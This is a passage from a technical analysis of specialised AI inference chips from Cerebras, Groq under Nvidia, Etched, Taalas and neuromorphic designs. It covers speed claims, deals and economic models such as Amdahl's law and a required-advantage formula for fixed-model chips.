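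The larger GPT-5.6 Sol is a better test. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (August 2026) announced a service that runs this model on Cerebras hardware at up to 750 tokens a second. That is up to 14 times as fast as the standard service, which therefore runs at about 54 tokens a second. However, the factor of 14 compares two services, so it is a less reliable measure of the difference between the two kinds of chip. OpenAI can run the standard service in large batches, which lowers each user's speed, and a GPU serving fewer users at once would be faster for each of them.

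Writing for Cerebras, Er (2026) says in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI* that Ultrafast is 11 times as fast as Anthropic's Fable 5 and 5 times as fast as Opus 4.8 in fast mode. These ratios compare a company's own figure for maximum speed with speeds that Artificial Analysis measured, and the models differ in size. The ratios are a fair guide to the difference in speed a customer might notice, but they don't isolate the chip's effect.

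Nvidia's largest claim is that a Groq 3 rack paired with a rack of Rubin GPUs has 35 times the throughput per megawatt of a rack of older Blackwell GPUs alone on trillion-weight models. Part of that gain must come from replacing Blackwell with Rubin, which has almost three times the memory bandwidth. The claim also assumes a price of $45 per million tokens. Customers paying that much presumably expect very high speed for each user, and batching helps GPUs least at such speeds.

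### OpenAI's agreement with Cerebras

In January 2026 OpenAI agreed to buy up to 750 megawatts of computing capacity from Cerebras. The capacity is due to come online in stages through 2028. The Decoder's *OpenAI signs $10 billion deal with Cerebras Systems* reports that the deal is worth more than $10 billion and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, is a personal investor in Cerebras.

The agreement transformed Cerebras, which had struggled to find customers. When it first filed to sell shares to the public in 2024, most of its revenue came from G42, a company in Abu Dhabi. By the end of September 2026 it had $26.1 billion of contracted work still to deliver, underpinned by the OpenAI deal, according to CNA's *Cerebras shares jump 17% on upbeat annual forecast, easing AI jitters* (2026). That is more than double the value reported for the deal in January, so OpenAI's commitment has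 probably grown, although the total also includes other customers.

Cerebras has had trouble delivering enough computing capacity. Its chief executive, Andrew Feldman, said in November that it lacked the capacity for a broad release of Ultrafast. *Cerebras Quartalszahlen* reports that the company is behind schedule on the OpenAI contract because it doesn't have enough data centres. Cerebras has contracted for 700 megawatts of data-centre power by the end of 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Rival Cerebras Rallies 13% After-Hours As Q4 Sales Forecast Blows Past Estimates* (2026). That is slightly less than OpenAI alone is due to receive by 2028. Cerebras expects revenue of $940 million to $960 million for 2026. At that rate, its contracted work would take about 27 years, though it hopes to triple its revenue in 2027.

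Microsoft became Cerebras's third major cloud customer in November, after Amazon and Oracle, according to ServerNews' *Microsoft стала третьим клиентом-гиперскейлером Cerebras* (2026). At the end of that month, however, Cerebras shares were 46% below their May IPO price.

### Nvidia's agreement with Groq

Nvidia signed a deal with Groq on Christmas Eve 2025. Most reports put the price at about $20 billion, though The Daily Upside's *In AI Chip Race, Nvidia’s Biggest Customers Become Competitors* gives $17 billion. Patel and Singh describe the deal as a non-exclusive licence to Groq's inference technology, though news reports often call it a purchase. Groq's founder and roughly 90% of its staff moved to Nvidia.

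Nvidia presented the resulting chip, the Groq 3, less than three months later. It has about twice the memory of Groq's first chip and almost twice the bandwidth, and Nvidia sells it in racks of 256 chips, with 128 gigabytes of memory per rack. *Nvidia begins production of Groq AI racks after $20B purchase* (Avcıoğlu, 2026) reports that full production had begun by 24 August and that the first racks would start running at the cloud company Nebius later in the year. Huang expected a quarter of the data-centre capacity for coding applications to use Groq chips.

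The Groq 3 also eases a supply problem. It uses no HBM, which is scarce, and Samsung manufactures it, whereas TSMC makes Nvidia's GPUs. Making more Groq chips is therefore less likely than making more TPUs to reduce the supply of other companies' accelerators.

Nvidia sells the Groq 3 to work alongside its GPUs. The GPUs do the prefill, which needs a lot of arithmetic, and the Groq chips do the decoding. Tom's Hardware reports that the Groq 3 seems to have displaced the Rubin CPX, which Nvidia had announced in 2025 as a cheap processor for prefill.

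Cerebras has also begun pairing its chips with GPUs. It announced a partnership with the GPU maker AMD in July 2026, and by November its cloud service was using AMD GPUs to process prompts. On 1 December NVIDIA (2026) announced that it would also work with Cerebras, pairing racks of GB300 GPUs with the current Cerebras system. Nvidia now supplies GPUs for use with the main rival to its own fast decoding chip.

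The two kinds of hardware have to pass the key-value cache between them. Investing News Network's *Cerebras and NVIDIA Collaborate to Accelerate Agentic Inference* describes software that copies it directly from one system's memory to the other's. At 50 gigabytes a second, a plausible speed for a single network link, a 42.9-gigabyte cache would take almost a second to move. At 750 tokens a second, the model could write about 640 tokens in that time, so the delay matters mainly for short answers. If the decoding system keeps the old cache, a follow-up with 1,000 new tokens requires moving only about a third of a gigabyte, which takes less than a hundredth of a second.

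### What faster writing does for research

Suppose a coding agent spends ten hours on a task, five generating tokens and five running programs and waiting for tests. A chip that generates tokens ten times as fast would cut the first five hours to 30 minutes, so the task would take 5.5 hours. By Amdahl's law, the task would still take five hours even if the chip were infinitely fast.

| Share of the ten hours spent generating tokens | Time with tenfold faster generation (hours) | Overall speed-up |
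|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8.2 | 1.2 times |
| 50% | 5.5 | 1.8 times |
| 80% | 2.8 | 3.6 times |
| 95% | 1.45 | 6.9 times |

Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol runs up to 14× faster with Ultrafast mode* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that those of its own research teams that normally start experiments overnight could instead get through several rounds in a working day. To finish two ten-hour tasks one after the other in eight hours with tenfold faster generation, token generation would have to take up at least two-thirds of the original time. That is plausible for the research uses OpenAI mentioned, which are searching documents, querying data and summarising the results. It is much less plausible for an experiment that trains a model, because the training run takes as long as before.

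Reasoning models gain more directly, since most of their work is generating tokens. A 50,000-token chain of thought takes about 15 minutes at 54 tokens a second and just over a minute at 750. A user could also keep the waiting time the same and have the model generate more reasoning, up to 45,000 tokens in one minute instead of about 3,200. Whether the extra reasoning improves the answer depends on the problem.

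A laboratory could also run ten slow agents in parallel, which would produce as many tokens as one fast agent and probably cost less. This works well for independent tasks, such as testing ten unrelated ideas, but doesn't help when each step depends on the result of the last. A project with 20 such steps, each like the ten-hour task above, would take 200 hours with slow generation and 110 with fast generation, however many agents the laboratory ran. Fast chips are therefore most useful for the chain of steps that holds up the rest of a project, while batched GPUs can do the other work more cheaply.

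Reinforcement learning combines both kinds of work. The model makes many attempts at a problem, a program or another model scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. In the simplest arrangement, the weights can't change until every attempt is finished. GPUs handle most of this well because they can generate many attempts in one batch, but the weight update still has to wait for the longest attempt.

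Suppose most attempts are 10,000 tokens long and a few reach 100,000. At 50 tokens a second, most finish in a little over three minutes, but the longest take 33. If the update takes ten minutes, a full round lasts 43 minutes. Chips that generated 750 tokens a second would finish the longest attempts in just over two minutes and shorten the round to about 12. A laboratory could get much of this gain by moving only the long attempts to the fast chips, if it could predict which attempts would be long.

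Real gains would probably be smaller. Many attempts involve running code, which a faster chip doesn't shorten, and the laboratory has to copy the new weights to the fast chips after every update. With ordinary GPUs, it can also avoid much of the waiting by starting the next attempts with slightly outdated weights, at some risk to the quality of training. OpenAI described using Ultrafast internally for incident response and research workflows, which provides no evidence about reinforcement learning.

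## Etched: a chip for transformers only

Cerebras and Groq gained their speed mainly from memory, and their chips can still run many kinds of neural network. Etched, a start-up in San Jose, California, planned to gain speed by giving up that flexibility. In June 2024 it announced Sohu, a chip that would run only transformers. By the time Etched delivered its first rack in July 2026, it had dropped this restriction and said its systems also ran other models.

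### What Etched took out

Etched wrote in *Etched is Making the Biggest Bet in AI* that its Sohu chip could not run convolutional networks, LSTMs, the recommendation models behind Instagram ads, or the protein-folding program AlphaFold 2. It could not train models either. Because the chip would run only one kind of algorithm, Etched could remove most of the control logic (the circuits that direct what a chip does next) and fill the space with arithmetic circuits.

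Etched used a count of transistors to show how much space there was:

- One multiply-add circuit takes about 10,000 transistors.
- Nvidia's H100 has 528 tensor cores with 512 of these circuits each, or about 270,000 in total.
- Together they take up 2.7 billion of the chip's 80 billion transistors.

By this count, only about 3% of the H100's transistors multiply matrices. Etched exaggerated when it attributed the vast majority of the chip's area to programmability, because a transformer chip also needs memory and links to other chips. At the usual six transistors per bit, the H100's 50-megabyte shared cache alone takes 2.4 billion transistors, almost as many as the multiply-add circuits.

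Power is probably a tighter limit than space. By Dally's figures, removing all the overhead from a GPU's matrix instructions would allow only about 1.3 times as much arithmetic for the same power. According to Etched's *Frontier Inference Clusters* (2026), AI chips already slow down to avoid overheating when they use their arithmetic units heavily, and often sustain less than half their peak speed. Adding more arithmetic units would not help such a chip much.

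### The claim of 500,000 tokens a second

Etched claimed that a server with eight Sohu chips would process more than 500,000 tokens a second with Llama 3 70B and replace 160 H100s. The throughput figure assumed 8-bit numbers, no sparsity, prompts of 2,048 tokens and answers of 128. AleksandarK reported a comparison figure of 25,000 tokens a second for eight H100s in *AI Startup Etched Unveils Transformer ASIC Claiming 20x Speed-up Over NVIDIA H100*.

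Most of these must be prompt tokens, which the chips read rather than write. A model with 70 billion weights needs about 140 billion operations per token. If eight H100s wrote 25,000 tokens a second and read 16 times as many, they would need nearly four times their combined peak speed. If the 25,000 includes the prompts, they would need 22% of it. If the Sohu server's tokens are counted the same way, it would write about 29,000 a second, divided among many users. The claim therefore doesn't show the speed for a single user, which is what Cerebras and Groq compete on.

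The twentyfold advantage would combine higher utilisation with a higher peak speed. Etched expected Sohu to reach over 90% of its peak speed, about 4.1 times the H100s' 22%. The remaining factor of 4.9 would require a peak of about 9,700 trillion 8-bit operations a second per chip. Nvidia's B200 reaches about 4,500 trillion, so it closed roughly half of the gap in peak speed before Etched delivered anything. Better GPU software could also narrow the gap in utilisation.

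The short prompts and answers helped too. Etched proposed batches that combine one user's 2,048-token prompt with one new token for each of 127 other users. By its figures, the chip would do 304 trillion operations per batch while reading 140 gigabytes of weights and 72 gigabytes of key-value cache. That is about 1,400 operations per byte, while Nvidia's H200 needs only about 200 to reach its peak 16-bit speed. Long agent tasks are closer to a case where each of the 127 users has a context of 128,000 tokens. Their caches would then total 5.4 terabytes, by Patel and Singh's figure for this model. The ratio would fall to roughly 60, and extra arithmetic circuits would be idle.

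### What Etched has built and delivered

| Stage | Status in mid-August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Announced | More than $1 billion in customer contracts; over 80% of peak speed on trillion-weight models |
| Manufactured | Working chips from TSMC, on the first attempt |
| Measured by outsiders | Favourable early tests by one customer, without figures |
| Delivered | A first rack, to the trading firm Jane Street |

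Etched (2026) announced the delivery on 18 August, a month after shipping the rack. Jane Street said it had tested the chip and was "pleased with the early results". But the firm has a financial interest in Etched, since it was already an investor and also led the new funding round (Stanciuc, 2026, *Etched raises $700M at a $21B valuation led by Jane Street*). Jane Street's decision to run real work on the rack is better evidence than a company benchmark, but it doesn't give other buyers a speed to compare.

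Darth Sahara (2026) made the same point a day later in *Стартап Etched за 26 дней удвоил оценку до $21 млрд*, noting that Etched had disclosed only its own claims and the Jane Street deployment. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Inference chip startup Etched raises $700M more at $21B valuation* that other potential customers can test the chips on a 2-megawatt cluster at Etched's headquarters.

The project has cost far more than Etched assumed when it first argued for the chip. In 2024 the company estimated that a custom chip would cost $50 million to $100 million, which a 1% saving could justify if running a model cost $10 billion. Etched has since raised $1.9 billion, and recovering that much would take a 19% saving on the same $10 billion. The money also pays for racks, factories and later generations of chips.

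### From transformers to inference in general

In June 2026 Etched announced that its systems were running Llama, DeepSeek, Qwen and Mamba. Mamba is a state-space model rather than a transformer, so it keeps a running summary of fixed size instead of a cache that grows with the text. Two years earlier, Etched had written that its chips would be "useless" if state-space models replaced transformers.

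Stanciuc writes that Etched was founded on the idea of etching a single model into silicon, but the 2024 design would have run any transformer. Another start-up, Taalas, does build single models into chips. *Frontier Inference Clusters* doesn't use the name Sohu, and it is unclear how much of the old design survives.

The new product has two main selling points, and neither depends on transformers. The first is low voltage. In *Etched*, an investor's account of the company, Hamid (2026) explains that a chip's switching power grows with the square of the voltage. Halving the voltage cuts the energy per operation to about a quarter, so the same power supports about four times as many operations. But transistors switch more slowly at low voltage. If the clock ran at half speed, the chip would need eight times as many arithmetic circuits to use the same power, and space saved elsewhere on the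 chip would be valuable after all.

The other is memory that many chips share over fast links. Unlike Groq, Etched combines SRAM with HBM. Stanciuc says the low-voltage chip is for prefill and the shared memory is for decode. If both work as described, Etched's advantage would come mostly from circuit design and networking, which competitors could copy without giving up programmability.

### Lu's model of how much to specialise

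In *Modernizing Amdahl's Law*, Lu (2026) asks how much of a chip should be specialised logic. Lu divides the work into a bounded part, where more computing would hardly improve the result, and a share S that keeps growing because more computing still improves the result, as with larger models or longer chains of thought. Lu assumes that this growing work also keeps changing, so only the programmable part of the chip can do it.

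Suppose a fully programmable chip finishes all the work in a time of 1. Designers then give a share x of the chip to specialised logic that is R times as efficient. The bounded work can use the whole chip, at a speed of (1 − x) + Rx. The growing work can use only the programmable part, at a speed of 1 − x. The total time is

T = (1 − S) / (1 + (R − 1)x) + S / (1 − x)

Specialising a very small share x saves about (1 − S)(R − 1)x on the bounded work and adds about Sx to the growing work. It therefore pays only if (1 − S)(R − 1) is greater than S, which is the same as

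S < 1 − 1/R

With R = 10, the threshold is 0.9. If S is 0.5, it is best to specialise one sixth of the chip. The bounded work then takes 0.2 instead of 0.5, the growing work takes 0.6 instead of 0.5, and the whole job takes 0.8 instead of 1, a speed-up of 1.25. The table gives the best choices for R = 10 and R = 3. The lower value is the middle of the range suggested earlier for how much more energy a GPU uses than a good specialised design. The speed-ups follow from Lu's equations.

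| Growing share S | Best specialised share, R = 10 | Speed-up, R = 10 | Best specialised share, R = 3 | Speed-up, R = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0% | 1.0 | 0% | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 17% | 1.25 | 12% | 1.03 |
| 0.1 | 44% | 2.8 | 52% | 1.5 |
| 0.01 | 74% | 6.0 | 81% | 2.3 |

The gains are small unless nearly all the work suits the specialised part. Even when only 1% of the work must stay programmable, a tenfold advantage yields only a sixfold speed-up. In Lu's analysis, limited memory bandwidth makes the best specialised share smaller still but does not change the threshold.

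### Work that grows but doesn't change

The weak point of the model is the assumption that growing work must be programmable, since the amount of work can grow while the type of work stays the same. If a laboratory runs the same transformer for ten times as long on each problem, it needs ten times as much of the same arithmetic. Etched originally bet that most of the growth would be of this kind.

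The model can be adjusted for this. Suppose 90% of the work keeps growing and R is 10, so that specialisation gains nothing under Lu's assumption. If the specialised part can do half of the growing work, the share that needs programmable hardware falls to 45% and the best speed-up is 1.3. If it can do eight-ninths, the share falls to 10% and the speed-up is 2.8. The case against a narrow chip therefore depends on how much of the running time is spent on operations its designers did not provide for, not on growth alone.

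Lu's own example of the TPU fits this reading. Google specialised it for matrix arithmetic in general rather than for one kind of model, and that arithmetic has remained most of the work. Nvidia did the same with tensor cores. This also makes things harder for Etched, because R now measures its advantage over chips that already multiply matrices efficiently.

R could fall further if programmable chips improve. IO+'s *EUCLYD takes aim at Nvidia with 100x more efficient AI chip* (2026) describes a Dutch start-up that claims its fully programmable chip can match the efficiency of a fixed-function one. The evidence so far is thin. EUCLYD's first chip uses 4.1 picojoules per multiply-add, more than the 2.2 in Dally's breakdown of a GPU's matrix instruction, though the two figures may cover different number formats and parts of the chip.

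### How much transformers changed from 2023 to 2026

In a 2024 post, Etched argued that GPT-2, from 2019, and Llama 3 had nearly identical designs and differed mainly in scale. That was a fair description of those two models, but Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model, had come out six months before the post. Mixture-of-experts designs later became common among the leading open models.

A mixture of experts still consists mostly of matrix multiplications, but it reuses each weight less. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, sends each token to 8 of 256 experts in most of its layers. In Etched's example batch of 2,175 tokens, each expert would receive about 68 tokens on average. With 16-bit weights, that is about 68 operations per byte, too few to use even an H200's full arithmetic capacity. A chip with more capacity would need still larger batches. It would also need some control logic to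 send each token to its experts.

DeepSeek's tenfold smaller key-value cache comes from compressed attention, which stores a short summary of each earlier token and uses extra multiplications to recover what the model needs. When many users have long contexts, this can bring nearly as large a gain as the tenfold advantage over the B200 that Etched claimed for Sohu. A GPU can adopt compressed attention through new software, but a chip with a fixed layout for attention might not be able to. This supports Lu's argument that the gains from better software can exceed the advantage of narrow hardware.

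Hybrid designs such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, from September 2025, use standard attention in only one layer in four. The other layers keep a running summary of fixed size, much as Mamba does. If the new steps in these layers took 20% of the original running time and a transformer-only chip couldn't speed them up, then by Amdahl's law, running everything else 20 times as fast would make the whole model only 4.2 times as fast.

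Sohu might have supported some of these changes, since Etched said it could handle "tweaks to future models". Mixture of experts and compressed attention arguably count as tweaks. Hybrids are harder to call tweaks, because they replace part of what makes a model a transformer. Etched also expected its chips to discourage such changes, since any rival architecture would have to run faster on GPUs than transformers ran on Sohu. Etched was using Hooker's hardware lottery as a sales argument, but the argument works only if the chips are common enough for model designers to care.

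### What would settle the question

Etched's decision to broaden its chip is evidence for Lu's view, because the company knew the chip better than anyone and had reason to defend the original idea. But it may have broadened it to reassure customers who feared being tied to one design, not because a narrower chip would have performed worse.

Better evidence would come from profiling the leading models of 2026 to measure the share of their running time spent on operations that a transformer chip designed in 2023 could not do. Etched's original bet would look reasonable if that share were 5%, but poor if it were 50%, even with a tenfold efficiency advantage. Outsiders can profile only open models, because the largest American laboratories keep their designs secret.

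An independent test could measure R by running the same model on an Etched rack and a current GPU rack, with the same waiting time for users. A large enough advantage could justify buying a chip that soon becomes obsolete. If a GPU lasts four years, a chip that does 20 times as much work per dollar matches the GPU's lifetime output in about two and a half months. A chip that does three times as much takes 16 months, and a change in model design during that time could leave the buyer worse off.

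The test should include Mamba as well as Llama. If the rack reaches a similar share of its peak speed on both, Etched has built a general inference chip and no longer depends on transformers. If Mamba runs far more slowly, the company still depends on transformers much as it did in 2024.

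## Taalas: one model built into the chip

Taalas, a start-up in Toronto, fixes a model's weights permanently in a chip's wiring, so every new model needs a new chip. Etched, by contrast, broadened its design before delivering it. Taalas unveiled its first chip, the HC1, in February 2026. In *The path to ubiquitous AI*, co-founder and chief executive Ljubisa Bajic gives the HC1's speed as 17,000 tokens a second for one user. AMD bought Taalas later that year.

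### Weights as wiring

Manufacturers build a chip layer by layer, with transistors at the bottom and metal wiring above. They print each layer's pattern with a photomask, which works like a stencil. In mask ROM, a kind of read-only memory, this pattern stores data by determining whether each transistor connects to a particular wire. These connections are permanent.

*Ankhdjet* (Pai, 2026) presents an open-source program that turns a model's weights into such a pattern. Each weight is +1, −1 or 0, and its transistor connects to a positive wire, a negative wire or neither. To multiply an input by its weight, the chip only has to add the input, subtract it or skip it. With inputs 5, 6 and 7 and weights +1, 0 and −1, the score is 5 − 7 = −2.

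Larger weights still need multiplication, but wiring can reduce the number of multiplications. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes grouping the inputs by weight. Suppose the inputs 2, 4, 1 and 6 have the weights 3, 3, 5 and 3. The chip adds 2, 4 and 6, multiplies the total by 3, and adds 5×1 to get 41, which takes two multiplications instead of four. A 4-bit weight has only 16 possible values, so a score over 2,880 inputs needs at most 16 multiplications. The wires that lead each input to its group store the weights in this design, which has not been built.

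Taalas keeps its method secret. Bajic says in The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (2026) that a single transistor stores four bits and also does the multiplication. Pai, who studied a Taalas patent filing, thinks the transistor only stores the weight and separate logic does the multiplication. The filing doesn't describe that part of the chip, so outsiders can't tell which account is right.

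Building the model into the chip saves space. The HC1 has 53 billion transistors, while storing 8 billion 3-bit weights in SRAM would take 144 billion, at six transistors per bit.

Only two of the chip's roughly 100 layers change from one model to the next, according to Futurum's *AMD Acquires Taalas to Advance AI Workload Optimization* (2026). Taalas says it can go from a finished model to working cards in two months. Intel's ETANN chip, by comparison, could load a complete new set of weights in about two seconds.

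### What still needs SRAM

The key-value cache grows with every token, so it has to stay in writable memory. Patel and Singh calculate that the cache of Llama 3 8B, stored as 16-bit numbers, takes up 537 megabytes at a context of about 4,000 tokens and 17.2 gigabytes at 128,000. Llama 3.1 8B, the model in the HC1, has a cache of the same size.

Even if all 53 billion of the HC1's transistors were SRAM, they would hold only 1.1 gigabytes, enough to cache about 8,400 tokens in 16-bit numbers or 34,000 in 4-bit numbers. The real limit must be lower because the weights also take up space. Taalas says the context length is configurable, but this chip can't hold the cache for the 262,000 tokens that Epoch AI assumes for agent work in its inference index.

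*Physical Foundation Models* (2026), a paper on fixed hardware, points out that chips like the HC1 solve only part of the data-movement problem. Hard-wiring the weights means the chip doesn't have to move them, but it still has to move the cache and the intermediate results.

### How good the first chip is

The HC1 is a single 815-square-millimetre die, close to the largest that manufacturers can make. TSMC produces it with 6-nanometre technology. A card draws about 200 watts, and a server with ten cards draws 2,500 watts.

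Taalas measured the 17,000 tokens a second itself, with 1,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. Nobody seems to have published an independent measurement, and in August Futurum still described the figure as awaiting validation. Anyone can try the public demo, though, and Willison (2026), in *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second*, wrote that it was so fast that a video of it would look like a screenshot. His observation supports the claim of extreme speed but does not show how much power the chip uses or what it costs.

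The Kaitchup's article *Taalas HC1* lists speeds for the same model of about 2,000 tokens a second on Cerebras hardware and 600 on Groq's. Since memory bandwidth hardly limits the Cerebras chip, the HC1's lead over it more likely comes from shorter paths and less overhead between steps. At 17,000 tokens a second, the HC1 has 59 microseconds for each token, or less than 2 microseconds for each of the model's 32 layers.

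Taalas gained some of the speed by compressing the weights to a mixture of 3 and 6 bits, which reduced the model's quality. Bajic acknowledges "some quality degradations" compared with the model on GPUs. The Kaitchup's author, who worked for Taalas as a contractor on evaluation and compression, writes that the compression "clearly impacts model quality". Neither gives a score. The next generation will use standard 4-bit numbers, which should improve quality. Training a model for low precision from the start might also help. Pai cites a model whose 2 billion weights were limited to +1, 0 and −1 in training. Its developers report quality comparable to ordinary models of its size.

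Bajic also claims that the HC1 uses a tenth of the power of rival hardware and costs a twentieth as much to build. Such comparisons depend heavily on batching. The table compares the HC1 with Google's Ironwood TPU running at its bandwidth limit, with 8-bit weights and an average context of 1,500 tokens per user. The HC1's energy figure includes its share of the server's energy use, while Ironwood's covers only the chip.

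| | HC1, one user | Ironwood, one user | Ironwood, about 930 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second for each user | 17,000 | 900 | 38 |
| Tokens per second in total | 17,000 | 900 | 36,000 |
| Energy per token (millijoules) | 15 | 670 | 17 |

The HC1 uses about 45 times less energy per token than a TPU serving a single user, but this advantage almost disappears when the TPU serves a full batch. A real TPU would fall short of its bandwidth limit, and the HC1 might do better with several users at once if different layers can work on different users' tokens.

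### From 8 billion weights to a frontier model

Bajic concedes that the HC1's model, Llama 3.1 8B, is "clearly not on the leading edge". It dates from July 2024 and, with 8 billion weights, was the smallest of three versions. The largest had 405 billion. A model with a trillion weights would be 125 times the size of the HC1's model.

Taalas expects its next-generation chip, the HC2, to hold 20 billion weights. Paresh Kharya, the company's vice president of products, told The Next Platform that even trillions of weights would need only a "few tens of chips". That is optimistic, since one trillion weights would take 125 HC1s or 50 HC2s, and two trillion would take 100 HC2s. Fifty chips is still far fewer than the 2,000 Groq 3 chips needed to hold a trillion 8-bit weights, though four of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs could store them.

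Taalas has simulated running DeepSeek R1 on its newer chips. The model has 671 billion weights and would fill 34 of them. The Kaitchup reports a simulated speed of 12,000 tokens a second for one user. At that speed, if a token passed through all 34 chips in turn, each chip would have about 2.5 microseconds to do its part and pass on the result. Sending a message between two cards can easily take a microsecond, so reaching that speed depends heavily on how well the links work in practice.

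Every chip in such a set holds a different part of the model and needs its own masks. Liu and colleagues estimate that hard-wiring OpenAI's gpt-oss, with 120 billion weights, in the obvious way would require more than 200 complete mask sets and cost $6 billion. Their own design fits the model on 16 chips that share 60 of 70 masks. It would cost $184 million to develop and $44.3 million for each new set of weights.

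Those updates would replace ten masks on each of 16 chips, or 160 masks at roughly $280,000 each. At that price, two new masks for each of 50 Taalas chips would cost about $28 million. This estimate is rough because mask prices vary by layer and manufacturing generation, but it is small compared with the cost of training a leading model, so the masks are probably not the main obstacle. A bigger problem is that all the old chips become useless when customers want a new model.

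### How long the chip has to last

Suppose a GPU earns its cost over four years, and a fixed-model chip has only one year before its model is out of date. The fixed chip must then do more than four times as much work per dollar each year to come out ahead. The time it takes to make the chip raises the bar further. If customers want a model for m months after it is finished, and the chip takes two months to make, then

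required advantage > 48 / (m − 2)

| Months that customers want the model | Months of use for the chip | Required advantage per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 46 | 1.04 times |
| 24 | 22 | 2.2 times |
| 12 | 10 | 4.8 times |
| 6 | 4 | 12 times |
| 3 | 1 | 48 times |

Epoch AI found that the top place on its capabilities index, which combines results from many benchmarks, changed hands 17 times from February 2024 to June 2026, or once every seven weeks on average. A chip that took two months to make would therefore typically arrive after its model had lost the lead, so even a cheap one would be no use to a customer who always wanted the best model.

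Most work doesn't need the best model, though. Llama 3.1 8B was already 19 months old when the HC1 appeared. The Next Platform adds that the time between major releases is lengthening and that users get attached to their models. The turnover on Epoch AI's index makes the first claim doubtful, at least for the industry as a whole. The second is more plausible, since a company that has built and tested a product around one model has good reasons not to switch.

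The four-year comparison also somewhat favors the GPU, because the GPU's work loses value as newer GPUs get cheaper to run. If speed per dollar improves by 41% a year, the rate that Del Sozzo and colleagues found, a year's work worth $1 in the first year is worth 71 cents in the second, 50 cents in the third and 36 cents in the fourth. The total is $2.57, so a fixed chip with a full year of use would need an advantage of about 2.6 times instead of 4.

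Liu and colleagues expect their hard-wired system to deliver 12.65 times as much throughput per dollar as H100 GPUs over three years if the weights never change, and 8.57 times as much if they change every year. Yearly replacement therefore reduces the advantage by about a third. Against Nvidia's newer GB300, which has 2.33 times the H100's peak computing per dollar, the advantage with yearly replacement would shrink to about 3.7 times. The study's speed comparison also uses a figure of only 45 tokens a second for an H100, far less than it could produce with a large batch.

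A twentyfold advantage, which Bajic claims for building costs, would cover replacing the chip every four or five months. Whether the HC1 has that large an advantage depends on the customer. The Kaitchup estimates that running Llama 3.1 8B on it costs $0.0075 per million tokens, compared with a price of $0.10 from Cerebras. An Ironwood chip bought for $25,000 and run for four years at the full-batch speed in the table would cost about $0.0055 per million tokens. That excludes electricity and the rest of the server, so the real cost would be higher, perhaps several times higher. Even so, replacing a fixed chip every year is probably too expensive if it competes for work that GPUs and TPUs can do in large batches. Yearly replacement is much more likely to be affordable where customers pay for speed.

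### What it can do for research

The HC1 can't train a model because its weights can't change. It is also a poor fit for reinforcement learning, since its wiring would be out of date after one round of training.

Small updates are possible. Taalas supports low-rank adapters, or LoRAs, which leave the original weights alone and add a correction. For a layer with weight matrix W and input x, the output becomes

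Wx + B(Ax)

Here A and B are two thin matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16.8 million weights. With 16 rows in A and 16 columns in B, they hold about 131,000 weights in total, 0.8% as many. The chip keeps A and B in SRAM and can load new ones at any time. Developers use adapters to teach a model a style or a narrow task, but an adapter is unlikely to make an old, small model competitive with newer ones.

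Adapters could also allow a limited kind of reinforcement learning. The fixed chip would generate the attempts while a GPU trained only A and B, and sending each new adapter to the chip would take very little time. Taalas has not reported doing this, and it would not help a laboratory that wanted to update all the weights.

The chip is better suited to stable, repetitive work, such as filtering training data or grading short answers. A grader that never changes also keeps results comparable over months. The HC1's speed would let a researcher generate 100 answers of 500 tokens each in about three seconds and keep the best. A single 50,000-token chain of thought would take just as long to generate, but it wouldn't fit in the chip's SRAM.

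A fixed chip could also write drafts for a larger model to check, as in speculative decoding. *Exstill* (2026), a paper proposing a rival design, describes Nvidia's Groq 3 racks in this role. How much a faster draft helps depends on the large model. For example, if the draft model proposes five tokens at a time and each check yields three on average, the large model still has to run one check for every three tokens, however fast the draft is.

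| Time for the large model to check a draft | Speed with drafts at 900 tokens a second | Speed with drafts at 17,000 tokens a second | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 milliseconds | 117 tokens a second | 148 tokens a second | 1.3 times |
| 2 milliseconds | 397 tokens a second | 1,308 tokens a second | 3.3 times |

As Amdahl's law predicts, a faster draft model helps little when the large model is slow. Drafting also suits a chip that can't be updated. When a laboratory changes the large model, the old draft model's guesses get worse and the system slows down, but the quality of the output doesn't drop because the large model still rejects bad guesses.

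### What Taalas had delivered by late 2026

In February, Taalas planned to have a mid-sized reasoning model on HC1 chips by spring and a frontier model on the HC2 by winter. In November, *Exstill* still listed the HC1 with Llama 3.1 8B as Taalas's only published design. Taalas labels the HC1 a "Technology Demonstrator" and offers access to it through a chatbot and an inference service.

AMD (2026) announced in August that it would buy Taalas and develop systems that combine its technology with AMD's Instinct GPUs. The deal closed on 17 November. 박 (2026) reports in *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략* that it was worth about $2.9 billion, of which up to $1.4 billion depends on conditions. AMD has not said which products will use the technology or when they will go on sale, according to *AMD купила разработчика ИИ-чипов Taalas* (2026).

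Futurum doubts that the HC1 line will continue in its current form. It thinks AMD mainly wanted the two-month design process and the engineers, who could build a customer's most stable operations into one part of a GPU. The customer then wouldn't have to scrap the whole chip whenever the model changes. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said in July that she expected GPUs to remain the majority of the AI chip market because they can run new models, according to Asianet Newsable's *AMD Buys Toronto AI Chip Startup Taalas*.

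## Brain-inspired chips: TrueNorth, Loihi 2 and NorthPole

Taalas saves energy by never moving a model's weights. Brain-inspired chips, also called neuromorphic chips, keep the weights beside the arithmetic circuits to save energy too. In many of them, a unit sends a signal only when its input passes a threshold, which avoids some computation. IBM's TrueNorth of 2014 and Intel's Loihi 2 follow this approach. IBM's next chip, NorthPole, drops these signals and runs ordinary neural networks. None of the three has trained or served a leading AI model.

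### How a spiking chip works

Nerve cells communicate through brief pulses called spikes. A spiking neuron on a chip imitates this by keeping a running total, as Pan, Zhuang and colleagues explain in *SpikingBrain2.0* (2026). Incoming spikes add to the total, which leaks away over time. When the total passes a threshold, the neuron sends a spike and resets the total.

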